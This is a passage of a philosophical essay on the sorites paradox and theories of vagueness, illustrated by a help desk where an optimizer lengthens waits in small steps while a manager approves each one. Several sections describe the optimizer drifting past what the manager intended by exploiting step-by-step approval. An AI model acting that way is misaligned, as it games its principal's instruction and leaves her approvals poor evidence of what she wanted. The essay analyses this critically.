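Some philosophers don't accept that people can have such probabilities. Nicholas Smith holds that we can't even guess that a particular hair marks the threshold of baldness, and Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age. Such thoughts do seem odd, and their oddness is evidence against epistemicism. It isn't very strong evidence, because the betting argument gives a reason to think the attitude makes sense even if nobody naturally has it.

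### What could put the line at one wait rather than the next

The most common objection to epistemicism is that nothing could make 12 minutes the longest reasonable wait rather than 11.9, since nobody chose that cut-off. *Vague, So Untrue* raises this objection against Sorensen and Williamson, arguing that the facts that determine meaning are probably too coarse to produce sharp cut-offs and that adding facts about context wouldn't help.

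Williamson replies that use determines meaning. People call some waits "reasonable" and not others, and the complete pattern of use fixes a line. Two communities that used the word in exactly the same way would have the line in the same place. We can't calculate the line because we know neither the whole pattern of use nor the function from use to meaning. He compares the line to long-term weather, which depends on the present state of the atmosphere in a way no forecaster can work out. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order?* describes his position as holding that our use fixes a single correct sharp interpretation of the language.

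This reply shows how there could be a line that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that use is detailed enough to fix one. Suppose half of all speakers would call a 15-minute wait reasonable, half would not, and nothing else settles the question. Williamson's answer, in Dorr's summary, is that falsehood is the default, so if nothing makes it true that the wait is reasonable, it is false. Dorr asks whether every tie can be broken this way, and gives the example of a name such as "Kilimanjaro" that is related in the same way to two slightly different candidates for being the mountain. A default in favour of falsehood doesn't select either candidate.

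The default also has an odd consequence for instructions. If opinion is evenly split on whether a 15-minute wait is reasonable or excessive, nothing makes it either one, so "keep waits reasonable" would exclude it and "avoid excessive waits" would allow it. The two instructions therefore set different limits, though a manager might think of them as interchangeable.

Watson draws a different conclusion from the same idea that meaning depends on use. Because actual usage is messy, he thinks we should expect the cases to which a word applies to be scattered through the grey zone. A 14-minute wait might be reasonable and a 13.8-minute one not. It would still be true or false that a given wait is reasonable, but there would be no single border. In a row that begins with "reasonable" and ends with "not reasonable", each switch from the first to the second makes a tolerance premise false. These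 switches outnumber the switches back by exactly one, so a scattered boundary means several false premises rather than one. A longer wait could also be reasonable when a shorter one isn't, which is hard to believe.

Graff also accepts sharp lines but holds that they shift with speakers' interests, so that the line is never where anyone is looking. For Williamson the line is simply hidden. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) suggests that one of the deepest sources of resistance to his view is the idea that every truth must be accessible to us. That fairly describes some critics, but the complaint about use concerns what makes the line exist, and someone who accepts undiscoverable truths can still raise it.

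### A false premise that is no particular premise

Supervaluationists agree that our use of "reasonable" leaves the matter open, and build their theory on that. There are many ways to make the word precise that fit everything our use does settle, called admissible precisifications. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Kit Fine developed the view in 1975, and Rosanna Keefe defended it at length in 2000.

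Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that an admissible line can fall at any of the 250 transitions, so that the last reasonable wait can be anything from 5 minutes to 29.9. Some claims then have these results:

| Claim | Lines on which it is true, out of 250 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A 12-minute wait is reasonable | 180 | neither true nor false |
| If a 12-minute wait is reasonable, so is a 12.1-minute wait | 249 | neither true nor false |
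| If a 15-minute wait is reasonable, so is a 12-minute wait | 250 | true |
| A 12-minute wait either is or isn't reasonable | 250 | true |
| Some transition leads from a reasonable wait to one that isn't | 250 | true |
| All 250 premises are true | 0 | false |

Premise 100, in the second row, fails only if the line falls between 12 and 12.1 minutes, and it holds on the other 249 lines. Each of the other premises also fails on exactly one line, a different one each time. On every line one premise is false, so the claim that some step breaks the chain is true. But no premise is false on every line, so it isn't true of any particular step that it breaks the chain. The argument is valid, and it fails because its premises aren't all true.

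This diagnosis explains some things better than epistemicism does. On this view, there is no fact about where the line falls, so a manager who can't find it isn't overlooking one, and surveying more callers would not help. The view does not have to explain how usage could set the line at 12 minutes rather than 11.9. It also explains why each premise seems acceptable, since none is false and each is true on nearly all ways of drawing the line.

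Keeping one line throughout the argument matters because someone who could choose a new line for each premise could make all 250 true. Premise 100 is true on any line except the one at 12 minutes, premise 101 on any line except the one at 12.1, and so on. Someone who reads "reasonable" generously at each step, and never asks whether the readings are consistent, can therefore approve the whole series, with each premise true on the reading used for it.

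### Can there be a last reasonable wait that is no particular wait?

The usual objection to supervaluationism is that an existential claim needs an instance. If there is a last reasonable wait, the objection goes, it must be 5 minutes, or 5.1, or some other particular length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a complaint about the "ontological honesty" of someone who asserts that there is a day on which a person stops being a child but, when pressed, denies that there is a sharp threshold.

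Supervaluationists reply that two different claims sound alike:

1. It is true that there is an n for which the wait after n steps is reasonable and the next one isn't.
2. There is an n for which it is true that the wait after n steps is reasonable and the next one isn't.

Supervaluationists accept the first claim and deny the second, because they think only the second amounts to a sharp boundary. Similarly, a rota can guarantee that somebody will be at the help desk on Saturday without guaranteeing that any particular person will be there. Supervaluationists use "true" much like "guaranteed". They mean that something holds however we settle what "reasonable" leaves unsettled.

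But no later event picks out the last reasonable wait, as Saturday does when a particular person turns up. This reply also makes truth quite unlike what we usually mean by it, since we normally think a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes them. Williamson used this principle to argue against supervaluationism. Supervaluationists accept that a 12-minute wait is either reasonable or not. If "a 12-minute wait is reasonable" is true exactly when such a wait is reasonable, and likewise for its denial, then one of the two sentences must be true. That removes the truth-value gap the theory depends on. Supervaluationists therefore have to give up the principle, at least for vague sentences.

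Fine argues that if vagueness belongs only to our words and not to the things they describe, we can expect general claims to be settled even if their instances are not. The general claim is about any way of completing the word's meaning, while each instance is about one particular way. Keefe, more pragmatically, admits that true existential claims without true instances are counterintuitive, but accepts them because she thinks the theory as a whole does better than its competitors. Her position is respectable, but a supervaluationist who takes it can't fault epistemicism just for being hard to believe.

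Supervaluationism has further drawbacks in logic. Supervaluationists keep modus ponens, the only rule the chain uses, but they have to give up some other methods of proof when the word "definitely" is added to the language. Domosławski gives the example of proof by cases. On their account of truth, if a 12-minute wait is reasonable, it follows that it is definitely reasonable, and if it isn't, it follows that it definitely isn't. Since the wait either is reasonable or isn't, proof by cases would let us conclude that it is definitely one or the other. Supervaluationists must block that conclusion because it would rule out borderline cases. They can fairly answer that this makes no difference to mathematicians, who use precise terms.

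Wright shows that "definitely" is also useful to people who reject this machinery. Someone who denies that "reasonable" has a sharp boundary may only mean that no *definitely* reasonable wait is next to one that is *definitely* not reasonable. This claim doesn't generate a paradox, unlike the claim that no reasonable wait is next to one that isn't. Sorensen had argued that anyone who rejects sharp boundaries must accept tolerance, and thus a contradiction, but Wright's formulation lets them avoid both.

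Epistemicists can fairly reply that if use is too rough to select one line, it's not clear how it can select a set of exactly 250. Domosławski points out that a sharp boundary would still separate the admissible lines from the rest. In the table above, 5 minutes is the longest wait that counts as reasonable on every line, so premise 30 is the first that isn't entirely true. Critics of supervaluationism often complain that it exchanges one unexplained boundary for two. Supervaluationists can answer that "admissible" is itself vague, but then the number of lines is vague too, and "true on all of them" is a less clear test than it first seemed.

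### A small loss of truth at every step

Other philosophers try to avoid sharp boundaries by letting truth come in degrees. An early proposal added a third value, "indeterminate", between true and false. It had the same difficulty as the supervaluationist's set, because it put one sharp line between true and indeterminate and another between indeterminate and false. From the late 1960s Joseph Goguen, Lotfi Zadeh and others used infinitely many values instead, represented by the numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true).

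If the truth of "this wait is reasonable" falls evenly from 1 at 5 minutes to 0 at 30 minutes, each step in that range lowers the degree of truth by 1/250, or 0.004. After n steps, it is (280 − n)/250. A 12-minute wait is reasonable to degree 0.72 and a 15-minute wait to degree 0.6.

The degree of each premise depends on the rule for "if". In the logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional is completely true if the second part is at least as true as the first. Otherwise it loses exactly as much truth as is lost between its two parts:

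degree of "if A then B" = 1 − (degree of A) + (degree of B), up to a maximum of 1.

For premise 100, A has degree 0.72 and B has degree 0.716, so the premise has degree 1 − 0.72 + 0.716 = 0.996. All 250 premises have this degree. People accept them because hardly anyone notices a shortfall of 0.004. H. G. Wells described something similar in 1908, when he complained that even faultless syllogisms involve "a certain rubbing and marginal loss of objective truth".

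Where the argument fails now depends on how validity is defined. On one definition, a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to completely true conclusions. The chain is then valid, but not all of its premises are completely true. Kenton Machina proposed that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. The chain fails that test, and so does a single step of it. The premises "a 12-minute wait is reasonable" (0.72) and "if a 12-minute wait is reasonable, so is a 12.1-minute wait" (0.996) lead to a conclusion of degree 0.716, which is lower than either. On Machina's account, the fault is therefore in modus ponens, because each use of it can slightly lower the degree of truth.

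The theory has trouble with compound claims. Its usual rule gives an "and" statement the degree of its least true part, so joining all 250 premises gives a claim of degree 0.996. The tolerance principle for the whole range is then very nearly true, although it leads from a complete truth to a complete falsehood. Williamson (2016) gives another example, about two heaps that match grain for grain. In a help desk version, two desks both have 17.5-minute waits, which are reasonable to degree 0.5. The claim that the wait is reasonable at desk A and not reasonable at desk B also has degree 0.5, but it should be completely false because the waits are the same.

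### Edgington's bound

Dorothy Edgington avoids both results with degrees that follow the rules of probability. The degree of a compound claim depends on how its parts are related as well as on how true each one is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her theory keeps classical logic, so the chain is valid and the problem is in the premises.

The shortfall of a claim is 1 minus its degree of truth. Her central result is that in a valid argument, the shortfall of the conclusion can't be greater than the sum of the shortfalls of the premises.

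To see why, we can borrow the supervaluationist's 250 lines and treat a claim's degree of truth as the share of lines on which it is true. Degrees need not be shares of anything, but shares obey the same rules. If an argument is valid, then on every line where the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. So the number of lines on which the conclusion is false can't exceed the total we get by adding up the number on which each premise is false.

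In the help-desk chain, premise 100 fails only where a 12-minute wait is reasonable and a 12.1-minute wait isn't, which is one line in 250. Its shortfall is 0.004, and the same is true of the others. Adding them up shows how far it is safe to rely on the chain:

- From 5 to 7.5 minutes takes 25 premises, so the shortfall of the conclusion is at most 0.1.
- From 5 to 12 minutes takes 70 premises, so it is at most 0.28. The claim that a 12-minute wait is reasonable has a degree of 0.72, so it uses up the whole allowance.
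- From 5 to 30 minutes takes 250 premises, and 250 × 0.004 = 1. The conclusion is allowed to be completely false, and it is.

This also explains why the same form of reasoning is harmless in ordinary life. Someone who uses two or three such premises can lose at most about 0.01 in degree of truth. The loss becomes large only over many steps, and no step needs to be worse than any other.

Wherever the line is drawn, one of the 250 premises fails, so the claim that they all hold has degree 0 on Edgington's probability-like calculation, compared with 0.996 under Łukasiewicz's rules. Edgington's version seems better here, since a principle that leads from 5-minute waits to 30-minute ones should not come out as almost true. It also handles the two desks, because the claim that a 17.5-minute wait is reasonable at one and not at the other is false wherever the line is drawn, and so gets degree 0.

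The decline doesn't have to be even. As long as it never reverses, the losses over the 250 steps add up to exactly 1, because truth starts at 1 and ends at 0. If some steps lower truth by less than 0.004, others must lower it by more. Halving the steps to three seconds gives 500 steps with an average loss of 0.002. Epistemicism is the extreme case in which the whole loss occurs in a single step.

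### Closeness instead of tolerance

Nicholas Smith proposes that we never needed tolerance. He replaces it with closeness, the principle that if two things are very similar in the respects that matter to a word, then the claims that the word applies to them are very similar in how true they are. For neighbouring waits at the help desk, the difference in truth is 0.004, so closeness holds at every step. Unlike tolerance, closeness doesn't produce a contradiction, because the small differences between neighbouring verdicts can add up to a large one over a long row.

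If every claim is either completely true or completely false, two claims that are very close in truth must have the same truth value, so closeness becomes tolerance again. Smith can therefore argue that what we know about vague words is closeness, that truth comes in degrees because closeness requires it, and that closeness looks like tolerance when we ignore differences too small to matter. This explains the mistake of accepting tolerance more naturally than epistemicism does, because someone who approves a six-second step has correctly noticed that it makes almost no difference.

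She misses the word "almost". Recording each step as "no difference" omits 0.004 each time, and a running total would reach 0.28 by 12 minutes.

### Exact degrees as sharp lines

The obvious objection to degree theories is that an exact degree is itself a sharp line. If nothing about our use of "reasonable" makes 12 minutes the last reasonable wait, it is hard to see what could make that wait reasonable to degree 0.72 rather than 0.73. On the even decline, there is also still a first step at which the degree drops below 1, from a 5-minute wait to a 5.1-minute wait. The degree theorist has one such line between complete truth and everything else, and infinitely many more between each degree and those above it. Mark Sainsbury commented that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it".

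Asking people wouldn't help. The share of callers who find a 12-minute wait reasonable can be measured, and so can the manager's chance of approving one on a given day, but both numbers describe how people behave. Anyone who says they also measure how true it is that the wait is reasonable needs an argument for that. Instructions such as "keep the service good" raise a further problem because they involve several things at once. A service with short waits and rude staff may be neither better nor worse than one with long waits and polite staff, nor exactly as good. But if degrees of truth are numbers between 0 and 1, any two of them are either equal or one is larger.

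A common reply is that the numbers are only a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to straight lines used to approximate a circle. A polygon with many sides approximates a circle much better than a triangle does, although a circle has no sides. Dominic Hyde similarly treats infinitely many values as a formal device, with no commitment to degrees of truth. The reply is sensible for the chain, because the diagnosis needs only that each step loses a little truth and that the losses add up, whether 12 minutes gets 0.72 or 0.73. But a model that isn't meant to be literally true doesn't explain what makes the premises slightly less than true, which was the question.

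MacFarlane (2019) argues in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that nonclassical theories share the feature of epistemicism that people find hardest to accept, which is that a word like "tall" imposes boundaries nobody can know. The supervaluationist's set of admissible lines has a boundary, and so does the range of waits that are reasonable to degree 1. MacFarlane doesn't accept epistemicism, but he argues that resisting it requires both a reason why vague words can't impose unknowable boundaries and a theory of meaning without such boundaries.

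## Theories on which each step holds but the steps do not add up

Many philosophers would rather keep some form of tolerance than call it false. Someone who approves a 12-minute wait and refuses a 12.1-minute one seems to misunderstand the word "reasonable", and anyone who thinks that such a pair exists has to explain why that impression is wrong. Since tolerance as Wright defined it leads to a contradiction, philosophers who want to keep it have to give up something else. Contextualists deny that one standard applies along the whole series. Defenders of non-transitive logic keep a single standard but deny that valid steps always join into a longer valid argument. Others accept that some waits are both reasonable and not reasonable.

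### A standard that moves with the judge

Contextualists hold that what a vague word applies to depends on the context, and that the context changes as a person works through the series. Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, points out, uncontroversially, that a man can be tall compared with male accountants and short compared with professional basketball players. He also claims, more surprisingly, that the cases a word applies to keep shifting during a conversation even after everyone has agreed on the comparison group. In a borderline case, a competent speaker can either apply the word or not.

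In a related proposal from 1981, Hans Kamp argued that accepting one sentence changes the context for assessing the next. Once someone accepts that a 12-minute wait is reasonable, a 12.1-minute wait is also reasonable in the new context, so each conditional in the chain is true. The general premise is not true, because no coherent context can include all the sentences accepted along the way.

Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, discusses a row of 50 patches running from red to orange. Two neighbouring patches both look red when someone judges them as a pair, but can look different when they are judged singly. She therefore limits tolerance to pairs viewed together. Relative to a context in which someone views both patches, if one is red, so is the next.

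Suppose the manager rules on each wait in order, approves everything up to 17 minutes and refuses 17.1. According to the contextualist, her refusal changes the context, so that 17 minutes and some of the waits just below it no longer count as reasonable either. Raffman calls this "backward spread". On this view, although the manager seems to have drawn a line between 17 and 17.1 minutes, the two waits never differed in any one context, because both counted as reasonable before the refusal and neither did afterwards.

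Supervaluationists warn against moving a vague term's cutoff from one premise to the next, but contextualists think ordinary speakers do something like this without noticing. On the contextualist view, the chain fails because it needs one standard throughout.

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, argues against the idea that a word like "reasonable" changes its content from step to step. Suppose the manager points at a list and says "if this wait is reasonable, then so is this one, and so is this one, and so is this one". She says "reasonable" only once. When someone says "Anna lives near here, and so does Ben", "here" means the same place for both, so "reasonable" should also keep its meaning throughout the manager's sentence. Yet her sentence is just as tempting as the usual argument, which repeats the word. A contextualist can avoid the objection by holding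 that context affects only whether the claims are true, and not what the word means in them.

In her 2014 book, Raffman abandons the view that vagueness is a form of context-sensitivity, according to Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words*.

### What cancels the earlier approvals

On Shapiro's theory, refusing 17.1 minutes cancels the approval of 17. His reason comes from David Lewis, who compared a conversation to a game with a running score. The score includes what the speakers have accepted and how precise they are being. If people accept "France is hexagonal" and then reject "Italy is boot-shaped", they have raised the standard of precision, and the sentence about France no longer counts as accepted. In the same way, Shapiro thinks, when speakers go along a row of men and call man 974 bald but man 975 not bald, they implicitly take back what they said about man 974.

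Sweeney, in *Contextualism and the Principle of Tolerance*, argues that this is ad hoc. In Lewis's example, a single standard of precision rises, and it can't be high and low at once. The help desk has no such standard. Its record contains an approval of 17 minutes and a refusal of 17.1, which do not contradict each other. Even if tolerance makes them conflict, it does not determine which to cancel. Cancelling the refusal would protect tolerance just as well, and an optimizer built to save money would do that.

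Sweeney tries two repairs on Shapiro's behalf. The first is that refusing 17.1 minutes presupposes that 17 minutes is unreasonable. But on the usual account, a claim and its denial share their presuppositions. "The Queen of England is rich" and "the Queen of England is not rich" both presuppose that there is a queen. Approving 17.1 minutes plainly does not presuppose that 17 is unreasonable, so on this account refusing it does not either.

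The second repair appeals to what the manager is disposed to say. Having just refused 17.1 minutes, she would refuse 17 if asked again, which explains why the later verdict overrides the earlier one. But if dispositions count, they also settle the waits that nobody asks about again. Suppose she would now refuse everything down to 15 minutes and approve 14.9. Then the new context has a line between 14.9 and 15, and more withdrawals only move it lower.

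A contextualist could answer that tolerance applies only to pairs that somebody is considering, and nobody is considering 14.9 and 15. If the manager did consider them, her dispositions would change again. This answer seems fair, but it gives up a claim central to Shapiro's and Raffman's theories, that no context contains a cut-off.

### Contextualism without tolerance

Sweeney proposes keeping the variation between contexts and dropping tolerance. Suppose a manager refuses a wait of 17.1 minutes and, when reminded that she approved 17, stands by both verdicts because she had to stop somewhere. She doesn't seem incompetent. She would if she approved an hour's wait because each wait was close to the one before, and citing the tolerance principle wouldn't excuse her.

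The proposal builds on Mark Sainsbury's idea that vague concepts are "boundaryless". Such a concept never requires anyone to separate two neighbouring cases, but that doesn't mean it forbids doing so. Sweeney replaces tolerance with a pair of permissions. A competent judge who has called a borderline wait reasonable may call the next one either reasonable or unreasonable. Wherever she draws the line, it holds in her context, and another judge (or the same judge next week) may draw it elsewhere.

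On this account, people accept tolerance because they confuse "may" with "must" and infer "no context has a line" from "no line holds in every context". This doesn't fully explain why people are reluctant to treat neighbouring cases differently. They seem to feel that something counts against it, beyond the lack of a reason to do it. Sweeney claims only to partly explain the paradox's appeal.

The permissions also do little to restrain an optimizer, which may treat each borderline wait in turn as reasonable. Sweeney requires every judge to get the clear cases right, so the optimizer has to stop before the first clearly unreasonable wait, but it could still reach waits of nearly half an hour.

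### A line that is never where anyone is looking

Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, thinks that there is a sharp line at any given time but that its location depends on people's interests. On her account, being tall is roughly having significantly more height than is normal, and what counts as significant depends on what someone cares about. Similarly, we can treat a wait as unreasonable if it is significantly longer than normal.

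People also have an interest in not wasting effort. Distinguishing 17 minutes from 17.1 takes attention and brings the manager no benefit, so while she is comparing the two, they are the same for her present purposes and the line can't run between them. The same thing happens if she turns to 14 and 14.1 minutes. Graff concludes that the line is never where we are looking, because looking at two neighbouring values makes their similarity important to us.

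At any moment, then, one of the 250 premises is false, as epistemicists also believe. But Graff can explain better than they can why tolerance seems true, because on her view each premise is true while someone is testing it. A manager could therefore test all 250 without finding the false one.

Stanley distinguishes this theory from contextualism because the word's content stays the same while the truth of the claim changes with the time of evaluation. He criticises both theories.

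An awkward consequence of Graff's view is that the interests can drift too. Suppose the manager spends the first savings on a new office. Going back to 5-minute waits would now mean closing it, so she has more reason to put up with 12 minutes. Callers may also have got used to longer waits, so that "significantly longer than normal" is measured from a higher norm. In both cases, earlier steps have moved the line between acceptable and unacceptable waits upward, and the next few steps still count as acceptable.

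### Tolerance only where the chain has a gap

In Haim Gaifman's contextual logic, the rules of reasoning restrict tolerance to "feasible" contexts. A context is the set of cases under consideration, and a feasible one contains no unbroken chain from a clear case to a clear non-case.

For example, a context might contain the waits from 2 to 5 minutes and those from 30 to 62. Tolerance causes no contradiction there. If 2 minutes is reasonable and 62 is unreasonable, tolerance makes every wait up to 5 minutes reasonable and every wait down to 30 unreasonable, but no six-second step crosses the gap between them. A context containing only two neighbouring waits, such as 12 and 12.1 minutes, is also feasible, so each of the 250 steps from 5 to 30 minutes is acceptable in its own context. Combining the steps would require a context containing every wait from 5 to 30 minutes, and tolerance does not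 apply in that context.

One objection is that this restriction just forbids the paradox, since nothing stops the manager from printing all 601 waits on one sheet and considering them together. But once she does, she can see that treating all neighbours alike is impossible, so plausibly she can no longer use the word tolerantly and has to break the series somewhere. The restriction also fits how people normally use "reasonable", because they rarely have to sort a continuous range of cases. An optimizer working in six-second steps creates exactly that kind of range, though it usually presents the steps one pair at a time.

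### Strict and tolerant truth

Another approach keeps the line fixed and lets the strictness of the verdict vary. *Tolerant, Classical, Strict* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2012) develops a proposal by its co-author Robert van Rooij. In its example, someone first sorts people into tall and not tall as best he can. He then has to say whether one particular person is tall, and he may adjust his first answer. If that person falls just outside his line, he might well call them tall, because they look so much like someone inside it.

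Suppose the manager draws her line after step 150, so that 17 minutes is the last wait she counts as reasonable. Call this the classical verdict. Two waits are similar if they are at most one step apart, which makes every wait similar to itself. Then:

- A wait is *strictly* reasonable if every wait similar to it is classically reasonable.
- A wait is *tolerantly* reasonable if at least one wait similar to it is classically reasonable.

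| Steps (n) | Wait in minutes | Classically reasonable? | Strictly reasonable? | Tolerantly reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 16.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 150 | 17 | yes | no | yes |
| 151 | 17.1 | no | no | yes |
| 152 | 17.2 | no | no | no |

Waits of 17 and 17.1 minutes are the borderline cases. The 17-minute wait fails the strict test because its neighbour, 17.1, is over the line, and the 17.1-minute wait passes the tolerant test because its neighbour, 17, is not over the line.

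Loosening only the standard for calling a wait reasonable would achieve nothing, since it would just move the line from 17 minutes to 17.1. The theory works because it also loosens the standard for calling a wait not reasonable. A wait is tolerantly *not* reasonable if it isn't strictly reasonable, so every wait of 17 minutes or more is tolerantly not reasonable. Both borderline waits are therefore tolerantly reasonable and tolerantly not reasonable.

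By the same rules, "if this wait is reasonable, so is the next" is tolerantly true unless the first wait is strictly reasonable and the next isn't even tolerantly reasonable. That never happens, because up to n = 149 the next wait is at most 17 minutes, which is tolerantly reasonable, and from n = 150 the first wait isn't strictly reasonable. So tolerance holds at every step, and it would hold wherever the manager had drawn her line.

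### Two steps and no further

What follows from tolerance depends on which standards of truth we require of the premises and the conclusion. Since there are three standards for each, there are nine possible definitions of a valid argument. If we require tolerant truth of both the premises and the conclusion, modus ponens fails. For example, it is tolerantly true that a 17.1-minute wait is reasonable, and that if a 17.1-minute wait is reasonable, so is a 17.2-minute wait. But it isn't tolerantly true that a 17.2-minute wait is reasonable.

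Cobreros and colleagues prefer to require strict truth in the premises but only tolerant truth in the conclusion. Modus ponens and tolerance are then both valid. If it is strictly true that a 16.9-minute wait is reasonable, we can take one step to 17 minutes or two steps to 17.1 and reach a tolerantly true conclusion, but a third step, to 17.2 minutes, does not. If a wait is strictly reasonable, its neighbour must be classically reasonable and the neighbour's neighbour must be tolerantly reasonable, but the next wait need not be even tolerantly reasonable.

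The two-step limit also applies to waits far from the borderline. If a 5-minute wait is strictly reasonable, the similarity of neighbouring waits guarantees only that waits of up to 5.2 minutes are tolerantly reasonable. Longer waits may be perfectly reasonable, but showing that requires another strict verdict. The limit is two steps because each step lowers the verdict by one grade of strictness. If waits up to a minute apart counted as similar, waits would be strictly reasonable up to 16 minutes and tolerantly reasonable up to 18, and two steps would cover at most two minutes.

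Ordinary consequence is transitive, which means that if B follows from A, and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Consequence in the logic of Cobreros and colleagues is not transitive. Michael Dummett claimed that transitivity is essential to any notion of proof. Cobreros and colleagues reply with a proof system for their logic that still lets people check arguments mechanically. They also point out that people seem to reason non-transitively along a sorites series, since most of us accept a step or two but not the whole chain.

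As long as the language can't express similarity or identity, an argument from strict premises to a tolerant conclusion is valid exactly when it is classically valid. The chain written out with all its conditionals uses only modus ponens, so it is still valid. It fails because three of its premises are not strictly true. A conditional is strictly true only if its first part isn't even tolerantly true or its second part is strictly true, and premises 149, 150 and 151, which lead from 16.9 minutes to 17.2, meet neither condition. All the premises are tolerantly true and can be asserted as conclusions, but reasoning from them requires strict truth, which these three lack.

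Elia Zardini's earlier logic, which inspired that of Cobreros and colleagues, also holds premises to a higher standard than conclusions, but it departs further from classical logic. Zardini counts as invalid the argument "5 minutes is reasonable; if 5 is, so is 5.1; if 5.1 is, so is 5.2; therefore 5.2 is", which Cobreros and colleagues count as valid. He can accept all the premises and place the whole fault in the chaining. This protects tolerance more fully, but it means that two uses of modus ponens in a row may fail.

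Holding premises and conclusions to different standards doesn't by itself prevent chaining. Nicholas Smith, who replaces tolerance with closeness, requires premises to be more than half true and conclusions to be at least half true, but his rule allows exactly the classical arguments, which can be chained. Carter, in *Keeping Vague Score*, starts instead from how speakers accept and reject claims in conversation. He reaches a non-transitive logic and argues that people find non-transitive reasoning plausible before they study any theory.

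MacFarlane's complaint about unknowable boundaries also applies to the strict and tolerant theory, which starts from a sharp line and adds a sharp edge on each side. The paper accounts for borderline cases but acknowledges that it does not account for borderline cases of "borderline case". It also treats similarity as perfectly precise. If the line is only where one person would put it on one occasion, a defender of the theory still has to explain how that line bears on whether 17 minutes really is reasonable.

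### Borderline waits that are both reasonable and not reasonable

Zach Weber, Mark Colyvan and Graham Priest hold that contradictions about borderline cases are true. They use Priest's Logic of Paradox, in which a sentence can be true only, false only, or both. Suppose waits under 15 minutes are reasonable, waits over 20 minutes are unreasonable, and only waits from 15 to 20 minutes are both.

In this logic, "if A then B" means "either not A, or B". It is both true and false that a 20-minute wait is reasonable, but only false that a 20.1-minute wait is. The conditional "if a 20-minute wait is reasonable, then a 20.1-minute wait is reasonable" is true, because it is true that a 20-minute wait is not reasonable. Modus ponens would then lead from two truths to a claim that is only false, so it isn't valid in this logic. Every premise is true, including this conditional, but we can't derive the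 conclusion.

Beall (2011), in *Finding tolerance without gluts*, agrees that keeping all the premises true is a virtue, but argues that a theory can do this without gluts, which are sentences that are both true and false. He accepts gluts elsewhere, in sentences such as "this sentence is false". His opponents also accept that we should posit gluts only if no consistent theory works as well, so a consistent theory with the same virtue would be a serious problem for them.

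He replaces "not A" in the conditional with "A is not assertable". On his account, no sentence is both true and false. A sentence must be true to be assertable, but some truths are not assertable. Suppose waits are reasonable up to 17 minutes, but we can properly assert this only up to 16. Tolerance becomes the claim that, for each wait, either it isn't assertable that the wait is reasonable, or the next wait is reasonable. This claim holds at every step, because up to 16 minutes the next wait is reasonable, and above 16 minutes we can't properly assert that the wait is reasonable. But we can't use it to infer from a reasonable wait of 17 minutes that 17.1 is also reasonable, because the wait of 17 minutes is not assertably reasonable, and 17.1 is in fact unreasonable.

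Replacing "assertable" with "known", a change Beall credits to Michael Hughes, gives the margin-for-error principle, and Beall notes that the result is close to epistemicism. It is unclear whether this preserves tolerance or only offers a substitute for it. The plain conditional, with an ordinary "not", is still false at one step, and a classical philosopher has to hold that the plain conditional isn't the principle that really attracts us.

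Beall replies that his opponents also have a version of the paradox that they must treat as the wrong one. They can't accept tolerance stated with a stronger "if" that permits modus ponens, so they dismiss that version as implausible, arguing that one man's baldness is never logically sufficient for another's. Beall answers that the full principle includes the similarity of the two cases. "If a 17-minute wait is reasonable, and another wait is only six seconds longer, then the other is reasonable too" isn't implausible.

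Weber also claims an advantage on sharp boundaries, because on his view there is no unique cut-off. A cut-off is a wait that is not reasonable although all shorter waits are. Every wait from 15 to 20 minutes is a cut-off, and so is 20.1, for a total of 52. But Beall proves that the theory also implies that each cut-off is the only one. (These claims are both true and false, so they don't rule out other cut-offs.) He concludes that Weber has multiplied sharp borders rather than avoided them.

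Priest, Colyvan and Weber also argue that the sorites has the same underlying structure as the liar paradox and so deserves the same solution. Beall thinks their test for shared structure is too broad. Curry's paradox, which concerns a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then everything is true", also passes the test, but they don't solve that paradox with gluts.

### Which standard applies to someone who walks the series

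On all these theories, a 62-minute wait is too long, both by the standard at the start and by the standard when the wait reaches 62 minutes, because they all treat the clear cases as fixed. The theories differ on intermediate waits. Suppose the manager would have refused a 20-minute wait when she gave her instruction. The optimizer has since raised the wait to 20 minutes, six seconds at a time, and she has approved every step.

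On the strict and tolerant theory, with the manager's original line at 17 minutes, the 20-minute wait is unreasonable by any standard, and her approvals don't change that. The mistake was to use a tolerant verdict as a strict premise for the next step. Software can easily make this mistake if its log contains only the word "approved". On the contradictory view, 20 minutes is both reasonable and not reasonable, as it was at the start. The optimizer has both followed and broken the instruction, and the theory gives no guidance on whether to go back. In Gaifman's logic, 2 minutes and 20 can form a context of their own with a gap between them, so the manager is free to refuse 20 minutes whatever she said about the steps.

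Contextualism is more permissive. Shapiro holds that a borderline wait is reasonable in a context if and only if the relevant competent speakers would judge it so. If 20 minutes is a borderline wait, it was unreasonable when the drift began and is reasonable by the time the drift reaches it, and no standard outside the two contexts determines which judgment is right. Graff's theory has the same result if the manager's interests have changed.

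But the instruction came from the first context. In a note that reads "I left the key here", "here" means the place where the writer was, and a contextualist can hold that the manager's order keeps the standard she had when she gave it. This isn't always the natural reading, since a hospital that promises "reasonable care" presumably doesn't mean the care that was reasonable in the year it made the promise. At the help desk, however, the optimizer's own steps moved the standard. The manager would have refused 20 minutes without those steps, so her approval once they have been taken is poor evidence that the result is what she wanted.

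Backward spread makes the drift harder to undo in small steps. Suppose she refuses at 24 minutes. If the optimizer reverses only its last step, it returns to 23.9 minutes, which she approved a moment ago but would now refuse. It has to go back to a wait she would still approve, which may be several minutes shorter.

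## The view that tolerance is part of the meaning and makes the intention incoherent

The theories discussed so far deny tolerance, limit where it applies, or change the logic that joins the steps. Incoherentists think the problem comes from what people learn when they learn a vague word. In the strongest version, tolerance is one of the rules for using "reasonable", and those rules contradict each other. The chain applies them correctly. On this version, a manager who orders reasonable waits has forbidden a 62-minute wait but also permitted every step towards it.

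### Wright's argument against the governing view

The paper in which Wright introduced tolerance attacks a common picture of language that he calls the governing view. It combines two claims:

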